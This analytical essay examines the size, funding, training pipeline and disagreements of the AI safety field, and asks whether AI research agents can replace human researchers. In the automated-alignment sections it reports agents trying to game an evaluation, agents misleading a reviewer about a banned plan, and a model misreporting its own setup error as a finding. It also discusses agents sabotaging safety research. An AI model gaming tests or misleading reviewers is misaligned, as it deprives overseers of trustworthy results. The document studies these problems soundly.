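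Staying quiet has not prevented that either. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and his colleagues were sincere. But a field with few public supporters is easy to portray as a front for one company. The accusation would be harder to sustain if trade unions, churches and consumer groups were making the same demands. The public is also less divided than politicians are, since majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast.

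The essay argues that the field should start with what already worries people, such as jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says that people who care most about these issues may still believe that AI could turn on humanity. Many in the field have resisted this approach because they feared that politicians would deal with the everyday problems and drop the catastrophic ones.

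That fear is reasonable, because a coalition can agree about who is to blame without agreeing on a remedy. A law that compensated workers or limited data centres might pass with broad support and still leave companies free to release untested models. But some remedies serve both purposes. An outside auditor inspecting a company's safeguards might find flaws that criminals could exploit as well as flaws that could let an AI agent escape. The field's best chance of keeping catastrophic risk on the agenda is probably to have its own people help write the coalition's demands, but it has few advocates to send.

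Organisations from outside the field have begun to campaign on AI safety. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing the danger of losing control of AI (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The lawsuit may fail, but it has brought the subject to people who would never read a technical forum.

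Supporters of stricter AI rules are also spending on elections, though some of their money comes from the industry. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency. The gift helps counter Leading the Future, but it also gives critics like Sacks another reason to say that the safety movement serves Anthropic.

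A broad movement would not require millions of people in the field, because most supporters of a cause vote, write to politicians or march rather than work on it full time. The field would need to supply organisers and people who can explain the risks accurately. The United States has only about 56 full-time advocates for the cause, so a few hundred more of these people could make a large difference, even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

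### Is the AI safety field one group?

The idea that a small group could save the world assumes that its members want roughly the same thing. A February 2026 survey of 59 people at a private summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gives some idea of how much they agree. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

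They agreed more about what the field was neglecting. They favoured advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations when asked which areas most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, although each could name up to three areas. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship.

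Opinion was split on how many resources should go to work on misaligned AI, the danger that led people to create the field. People who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more, and those who expected it later tended to want fewer. A leader who expects AGI later might move staff away from the work that a leader who expects it sooner considers most urgent.

Even this overstates the agreement in the field, because the organisers invited people who already shared many beliefs. One critic estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also complained that the survey partly measured what the guests had just read, because popular memos at the summit had stressed the danger of people seizing power. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the guests themselves had voted them up. Another critic named several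 groups with distinct outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic researchers and Anthropic. A guest thought about half of these groups had decent representation.

The sharpest disagreement is over Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls it "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company has used its careful image to attract investors and staff, and has lobbied for rules that suit it. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the organisers also allege that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York.

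More than 1,000 people have signed the statement calling Anthropic hypocritical, but that number is weak evidence of opinion within the field. The signers include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, signed too. People can sign whether they think Anthropic is too reckless or think it exaggerates the danger. Exame also points out that the statement is a judgement on the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

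People who take the danger equally seriously can disagree about Anthropic for strategic reasons. Albergotti describes a debate between two safety commentators, Liron Shapira and Rob Miles. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried, but argued that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem, though he would have preferred nobody to be moving towards superintelligence. Many of Anthropic's staff seem to share part of that view, since they made up 533 of the 1,134 people who signed the July letter about slowing AI down.

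The Center for AI Safety says safety organisations don't criticise Anthropic more because the company's leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers fear losing grants or job prospects. The claim about funding is exaggerated. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone awarded more than $205 million for work on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024. But the worry could become more justified. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. If a large part of what they give goes to AI safety, many organisations that ought to scrutinise Anthropic will depend on its founders.

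These divisions offer some protection against groupthink, since someone is usually willing to attack the prevailing view. They also mean that fewer people work towards any one goal. A researcher who thinks Anthropic should win the race and a campaigner who wants it to stop both count towards the field's total, but neither adds to the other's effort. The 56 full-time American advocates counted in 2025 all supported some kind of AI governance, but they did not all ask Congress for the same thing.

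## How fast can the field grow?

Thousands of people apply for AI safety training every year. Most are rejected, and many who finish a programme struggle to find a job, while employers complain that they can't fill senior posts. The field is probably shortest of people experienced enough to supervise newcomers, and their number limits how fast it can grow.

### From application to fellowship

Most newcomers to technical safety work enter through a fellowship. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a rough progression of programmes. People can start with introductory courses such as BlueDot's, which are fairly easy to get into, then join programmes where they do a first research project under a mentor, and then apply for competitive, usually full-time fellowships such as MATS. The 12-week MATS fellowship in summer 2026 offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000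 of computing power.

Applying to AI safety fellowships takes a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant describes spending 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS. Thirteen of those hours went on separate applications to individual mentors, and the rest on a general form, a coding assessment and a work test.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the figures for the summer 2026 round:

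| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to individual mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted a mentor's interest | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Three rounds earlier, MATS received only 878 applications, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). Some of the increase comes from people reapplying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before.

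Luck plays a large part in who gets into MATS. In MATS (2026), fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings their mentors later gave them, depending on the round. Scores on the coding assessment helped to predict who got in but not how well they did afterwards. The selection may still be useful, because mentors never rate the people they turn away, and the weakest applicants might have done badly. But MATS probably rejects many stronger applicants who would have done as well as those it accepts. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant recalls rejections from eight of the nine MATS research groups they applied to, and from two other fellowships before that.

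Other programmes are even more selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published writing on hiring in the field, states that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from the reviewer's own unpublished research. The review also found that many fellowships do not fill all their places, so adding places would not by itself let many more people in.

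### From fellowship to job

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. The main obstacle for technical organisations was a shortage of senior researchers, meaning people who can set a research direction and supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more.

Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision. That is hard on newcomers, who usually learn to work independently by working under somebody experienced. Employers also need to avoid hiring mistakes, so they rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. One employer complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship helps because it gives a known safety researcher several months to watch a newcomer work.

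Some large organisations could have supervised and trained more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring. Frontier companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety research into their products, because the work requires years of industry experience. Employers also expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI tools take over more of the work junior staff do.

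Policy jobs have further requirements. The MATS interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that candidates may have to live in Washington or Brussels, hold the right citizenship or get a security clearance.

MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study, and few of the interviews covered governance. But job advertisements support the main finding. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count excludes frontier companies and unadvertised jobs.

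### Where do all the fellows go?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Dedicated safety organisations can't be hiring most of them. McAleese counted a little over 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff at these organisations in 2025. Growth of 21% a year would create about 130 new posts, or one for every 15 to 19 fellows.

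Yet MATS says that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If the same were true of everyone finishing in 2026, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would enter the field, more than the roughly 1,100 FTEs McAleese counted altogether.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different groups, since some of the fellows study policy. The non-technical organisations McAleese counted had about 500 FTEs and were growing by about 30% a year, which adds about 150 posts a year. Even with those included, there is only one new post for every seven to nine fellows.

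Repeat fellowships explain a little more. An analysis of 647 participants and alumni of nine relatively advanced programmes found that 11% went on to another fellowship. The share is probably higher for less advanced programmes, because programmes such as MATS advise applicants to do another research programme first. But even if a fifth of fellows go on to another programme, about 1,800 different people finish without doing so.

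Posts outside the counted organisations matter more, because many people work on safety at universities, frontier companies and other places that McAleese's lists largely miss. If Qureshi's "few thousand people" means 3,000 and their number grows by 25% a year, that would create 750 new posts. If one person in ten leaves each year, another 300 posts would become vacant. Even if former fellows got every one of these jobs, about 750 of the 1,800 fellows would still have no post.

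Some of those 750 would be students returning to their degrees. Others might be doing safety research without a job. In an older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. If nobody gave both answers, the total is 78%, close to the 80% that MATS now advertises, but only about half of respondents had such a job or internship.

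The 80% may also be too high for fellowships in general. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do. A quick count across several programmes also came to about 80%, but it was made partly with AI tools and without a fixed definition of safety work.

A shortage of junior jobs is therefore part of the explanation, although nobody has good enough data to say how large a part. This is consistent with employers' complaints about unfilled posts, because most of those posts require experience that new fellows don't have.

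### How fast can supervisors multiply?

If a shortage of senior researchers limits growth, the field can expand only as fast as it produces or recruits more of them. A simple model shows how this works, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to become a senior researcher in AI safety or how many juniors do.

Suppose that 100 senior researchers each train three juniors over four years, and that half of the 300 juniors become senior. After four years there are 250 senior researchers, who can then train 750 juniors. With s for the number of juniors per senior researcher, p for the share who become senior and T for the years of training, the annual growth rate is:

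(1 + s × p)^(1/T) − 1

Under these assumptions, the number of senior researchers grows by a factor of 2.5 every four years, or about 26% a year. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Annual growth in senior researchers | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 10 years |
| Each senior researcher trains four juniors | 32% | 8.4 years |
| Two-thirds of juniors become senior | 32% | 8.4 years |
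| Training takes three years | 36% | 7.5 years |
| One in ten senior researchers leaves each year | 21% | 12 years |

Making training a third faster raises the growth rate more than increasing the number of juniors or their success rate by a third. Faster training also lets new senior researchers start training others a year earlier, so its effect compounds. It has the largest effect whatever numbers the model starts with.

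People who train for less time may not learn enough. If cutting training to three years reduced the share who became senior from a half to less than a third, growth would be slower than before. The MATS interviewees thought the skill juniors most need, judging which research directions are promising, was also the hardest to teach. They found even a three-month fellowship too short to show who could work independently and who only did well under close supervision. MATS offers some fellows 6 to 12 more months, and in recent rounds it accepted about 80% of those who applied for them, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

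Employers' preferences may be keeping p low. The interviewees mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on somebody else's research agenda. A junior who does only that for four years may become very good at it without learning to set an agenda or supervise anyone.

Giving each senior researcher more juniors may be easier. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and fellows could expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Some mentors can take on far more fellows. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, for example, has worked with about 60 over the years. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help them plan their work and get past obstacles. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so the field could hire people for this job who would never count as senior researchers in the model.

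The field can also recruit senior people from outside. Bringing in 50 of them over the first four years would raise growth to 32% a year, the same rate as if every senior researcher had trained four juniors instead of three. To keep growing at that rate, the field would have to bring in 150 over the next four years, because it would have tripled in size.

### Is money or supervision the tighter limit?

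Money for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of senior researchers could in any version of the model. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. These are its five largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff for AI safety (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
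| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

The total more than triples, from $525 million to about $1.7 billion. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, but the largest is well supported. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and supporting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Transformer's figure of $205 million for roughly 2024 and 2025 was much too low, perhaps because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all of its grants.

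If one person costs $300,000 a year, including computing power and office costs, $1.7 billion would pay for about 5,800 people for a year. Many grants cover several years, but even if the money were spread over three years, it would support about 1,900 people, more than all the dedicated organisations employed in 2025. The number of senior researchers available to lead them can't have tripled in a year.

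Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main limit is staff time. In May 2026 one of its staff wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which estimates that a newly hired grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually stays unspent for another year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at only 30 to 60. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists about 100 full-time equivalents at the five largest funders, but it doesn't say how many of them choose grants.

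A commenter who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The commenter could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. The fund's temporary staff move millions of dollars to groups like these after investigating for a month or two, so the commenter didn't see why Coefficient Giving needed so many more people to do the same.

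The reply was that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, because its extra projects are worth less than other uses of the money, or because nobody has reviewed its request yet. Coefficient Giving also wanted its new staff to work out what was missing and find people to start it, which takes much longer than answering applications. This is a reasonable defence of hiring grantmakers, but it also supports part of the objection, since an organisation waiting for a review is short of money even if its funder isn't.

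Coefficient Giving has since tried to shorten the queue. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated them. It is also making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Larger grants save staff time but make the field depend more on a few judgements about whom to back.

Supervision probably limits most research organisations more than money does, but money is still scarce for work that the main funders avoid. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, doesn't fund some entire categories of projects. A larger supply of senior researchers would not have helped the American advocacy group that most large funders had refused to support.

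Money can also ease the shortage of supervisors by attracting experienced people from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries. It also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These mathematicians would know how to run a research group, though they might need time to learn which safety problems matter.

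Much more money may arrive soon. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion. The money will support many causes, but if 1% of it went to AI safety in one year, that would exceed Coefficient Giving's planned spending for 2026. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, which gives the field a few months to hire people who could spend the money well.

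### Managers and founders

Fellowships produce far more researchers than managers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that around 2,000 people would train as safety researchers in 2026, compared with about 300 for other roles. One policy fellowship received thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it.

The shortage is worst in senior operations roles, which involve running an organisation day to day. Employers want someone who has managed a growing organisation and cares about AI safety, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that they mostly have to choose between committed junior candidates and less committed experienced ones. Filling one of these roles can let an organisation hire several researchers.

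The field does little to encourage people to lead. Running a safety organisation brings more responsibility than research does but often no more pay or status. When a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of duty, which hides the shortage of leaders and means the organisation does less research.

Evidence of a shortage of founders is weaker. The same review found only anecdotes, and no sign that the incubators that help people start organisations lack good candidates. Coefficient Giving clearly wants more founders. It has launched a public call for them, *Project Tailwind*, and its staff can list dozens of projects they would like somebody to start. But potential founders may already exist and lack support, because incubators and funders look for credibility that people usually earn through research.

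The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed that hardly any pools of experienced fieldbuilders existed outside the AI safety community. Some readers thought the field was looking in the wrong places. One pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about 4 million members, and to labour, religious and health movements that have organised people for decades. The reviewer replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no job title or professional community. The objection is convincing for jobs such as building local groups or running campaigns, but less so for jobs such as choosing research fellows, which require detailed knowledge of the field.

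### Does safety training supply capabilities teams?

Faster growth could backfire if safety programmes train people who then make AI more powerful. The forum commenter Marais quotes the view that most fellowships act as "internship programmes for the labs", meaning the frontier companies. Some of these companies run their own safety fellowships.

The available figures suggest that a small share of safety fellows go on to capabilities work or non-safety roles at frontier companies. In a rough 2025 estimate covering more than 600 fellows and alumni, about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 3.7% said they worked on capabilities. At the 4.5% rate, about 100 of the fellows finishing in 2026 would take non-safety roles at frontier companies. This is nearly as many as the new technical posts at dedicated safety organisations,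 but less than 1% of the combined staff of the four frontier companies that Glass.ai studied.

A newer survey of alumni, conducted in 2025 and analysed in MATS (2026), doesn't settle the matter. It recorded between 50% and 100% of each year group at a frontier company and nearly all alumni at a safety organisation, so the categories must overlap. They also don't separate safety teams from capabilities teams. The survey was voluntary, and alumni who had left safety work had less reason to answer.

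None of these figures measures how many fellows would have joined capabilities teams without a fellowship. Strong programmers could always get jobs at AI companies, and some fellows might have gone there sooner if nobody had trained them in safety. A programme could lose fewer people to capabilities work by admitting only those already committed to reducing AI risk. But many of them would have gone into safety work anyway, so the programme would also change fewer careers.

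## Do AI systems that do safety research reduce the number of people needed?

It takes years to train a senior safety researcher, but a company can start another AI agent in seconds. If agents could do good safety research, a few hundred people directing them might achieve as much as a field many times larger. Aschenbrenner's hopeful scenario, in which automated researchers do most of the alignment work, depends on this.

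Frontier companies are also counting on AI to help with safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, gives help with alignment as one reason the company is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that safety research increasingly needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

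In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute call automating alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, though they doubt it will work as planned. They name Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer among the people who have proposed versions of it. Developers would first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly working against them. The agents would then help gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe, and that generation would do the same for its successor. People would hand over more of the work each time, until the agents were better than humans at all of it.

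### What research agents can do

OpenAI has published detailed figures on its own agents. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks they completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September post. Success depended heavily on the kind of task:

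| Kind of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 29% figure matters for safety because testing a model for dangerous behaviour often requires building a realistic environment where it could misbehave.

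In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

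The best score in an October round was 65%, so models may soon pass some of these tasks if the two rounds are comparable. But a partly correct answer can be worse than none. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look harmless.

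AI agents seem weakest at open-ended research. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* describes an August 2026 study, co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in which agents abandoned promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. The study assessed only two agent-written papers, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI found similar faults.

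### Experiments on alignment

Anthropic has tested its agents on alignment research. In an experiment from April 2026, a weak model taught a stronger one which of two chatbot answers was better, just as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers got the score to 0.23 in seven days. Nine Claude agents then got it to 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

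The winning method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and that Anthropic considered the problem unusually easy to automate because success was measured by a single number.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed in August with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and checked the model's scores on public tests. The agents shared their results and code. For all ten problems, the best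 method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher.

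The comparison favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' main advantage may have been that they could easily try many ideas. Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that started from the researchers' ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. The second result matters more for the size of the field because it suggests that experienced people added little to the search for methods, although people had already chosen the problems and the tests.

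In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten problems, so the two versions may differ more in ways nobody measured.

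### The work left for people

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work, and its part costs people no time at all. People still have to do the rest, so by Amdahl's law the whole job can go faster by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of work AI takes over | Maximum speed-up | People needed to do the work of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1,500 |
| 80% | 5 times | 600 |
| 90% | 10 times | 300 |
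| 99% | 100 times | 30 |

A few hundred people could do the work of a few thousand only if AI took over about 90% of it. People also have to explain tasks and check results. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work would have taken, automating 90% of the work makes it only 3.6 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it 5 times as fast. In its September post, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to fill more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

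OpenAI's 46% is the share of tasks agents completed among those researchers chose to give them, not a share of all research work, so using it as f would overstate the maximum speed-up at almost 2 times. If those tasks made up 30% of researchers' work and agents finished 46% of them, f would be about 14% and the maximum speed-up about 1.2 times. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Work that looks finished can also still need a lot of correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

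The success rate can also understate what agents contribute, because an agent that needs help once during a task may still save somebody hours. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a rough idea of f, though it measures opinion. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done, which corresponds to an f of 40%. At that rate, 300 people with agents could do the work of 500 without them. This estimate may be too high, because people who have organised their work around agents would find it disruptive to lose them.

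### Would safety research gain any ground?

Capabilities researchers use the same agents, so automation may bring dangerous AI sooner as well as speed up safety research. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is ten years away and the necessary safety research will take nine. If agents double the speed of safety research but triple the speed of capabilities research, dangerous AI arrives after 3.3 years and the safety research takes 4.5. To finish in time, safety research would have to go another 1.35 times as fast. With a λ of 0.5, that would take about 1.8 times as many people, whereas without automation the current number would have been enough.

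Capabilities research may gain more from AI than safety research does, because its researchers can train a model, measure its ability and adjust the training, whereas nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Chen and colleagues add that harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would slow experiments, and they worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. Infobae reports one small sign of such a difference at OpenAI. Some researchers who worked on the basic training of GPT-6.2 Astra said that an AI agent had contributed important ideas, but the safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named.

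The best reply is that companies choose what their agents work on, and a company with a lead could assign most of them to safety for a while. OpenAI says it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that it will slow down or stop if it finds the risk unacceptable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, calling on companies to slow down voluntarily. He also wanted mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

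OpenAI's staff have so far spent more time on safety as the company's agents have improved. Recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from both new staff and transfers from other teams, and it sped up after the attack on Hugging Face. This is only one company's experience, but it doesn't suggest that agents have made safety staff unnecessary.

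### Checking research by untrusted systems

An AI system could sabotage safety research to mislead its developers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Agents may also make errors that no person would make, and reviewers won't know to look for them.

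Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, and an eleventh paper that relies on the same assumption won't reduce that 5%.

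In the August study's work on flattery, for example, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. A system running on the same model as the agents reviewed their code before each experiment. A later check flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

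Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose these errors, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that an error about whether a superintelligent system is safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone finds it. They see some hope in methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones, such as debate between AI systems. Existing versions of these methods still depend on human judgement at some points and don't yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

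In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says basic methods of this kind have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many methods will break down once models are far smarter than people. In the same article, Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

For problems with good tests, a few people can already direct a great deal of automated work. But when people judge whether all the evidence shows that a new system is safe, more research gives them more to check. If AI agents produce ten times as many papers, the field needs more reviewers, or it has to trust AI systems to do most of the reviewing.

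### Computing power as a measure of effort

If AI agents do much of the research, the computing power available to safety researchers may matter more than their number. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and at least $5.75 million. The $12,000 of computing power that MATS gave each fellow for a 12-week programme would last five days at the median rate.

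Paying for AI use would reduce the number of people the field can fund. The five largest funders expect to give $1.73 billion in 2026, which would support about 5,800 people for a year at $300,000 each. It would support about 1,900 if each person also used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, and about 290 if each used as much as the heaviest users. OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than the list price, which would give its staff an advantage over researchers at non-profits.

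OpenAI's staff survey allows a rough comparison between the value of people and computing power. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Respondents therefore seemed to value 1% of the team's computing power somewhat more than 1% of its headcount.

Computing power is also easier to take away than staff. OpenAI did not have to dismiss anyone to break its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team. Restricting a risky model also doesn't automatically free computing power for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power they used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of that fall.

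Still, computing power can't replace people who know how to use it. Each experiment in the August study needed only half an hour on one processor, and the study depended on people choosing good tests. More computing power would not help much with advocacy either. The best measure of a company's safety effort would include both the number of safety staff and the share of the company's computing power they control, but frontier companies don't appear to publish that share.

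### What happens to junior researchers?

Automation currently favours experienced staff. The employers MATS interviewed said senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix. Juniors often accept what the agent produces, and somebody later has to rewrite the tangled code.

Most of the technical organisations expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. They predicted this in late 2025, before most of the progress that OpenAI has measured, so the change may come sooner.

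If employers hire fewer juniors, the field will have fewer senior researchers later. In the earlier model, where each senior researcher trains three juniors at a time, the number of senior researchers grows by 26% a year. If agents replaced half of those juniors, growth would fall to 15% a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 16 years instead of 10.

Agents might also make training easier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix faulty experiments, but attendance has fallen as agents have taken over the troubleshooting, and one team has ended its sessions. If such help let each senior researcher supervise six juniors instead of three, growth would rise to 41% a year. Juniors who direct agents could also start choosing experiments and judging results much earlier in their careers.

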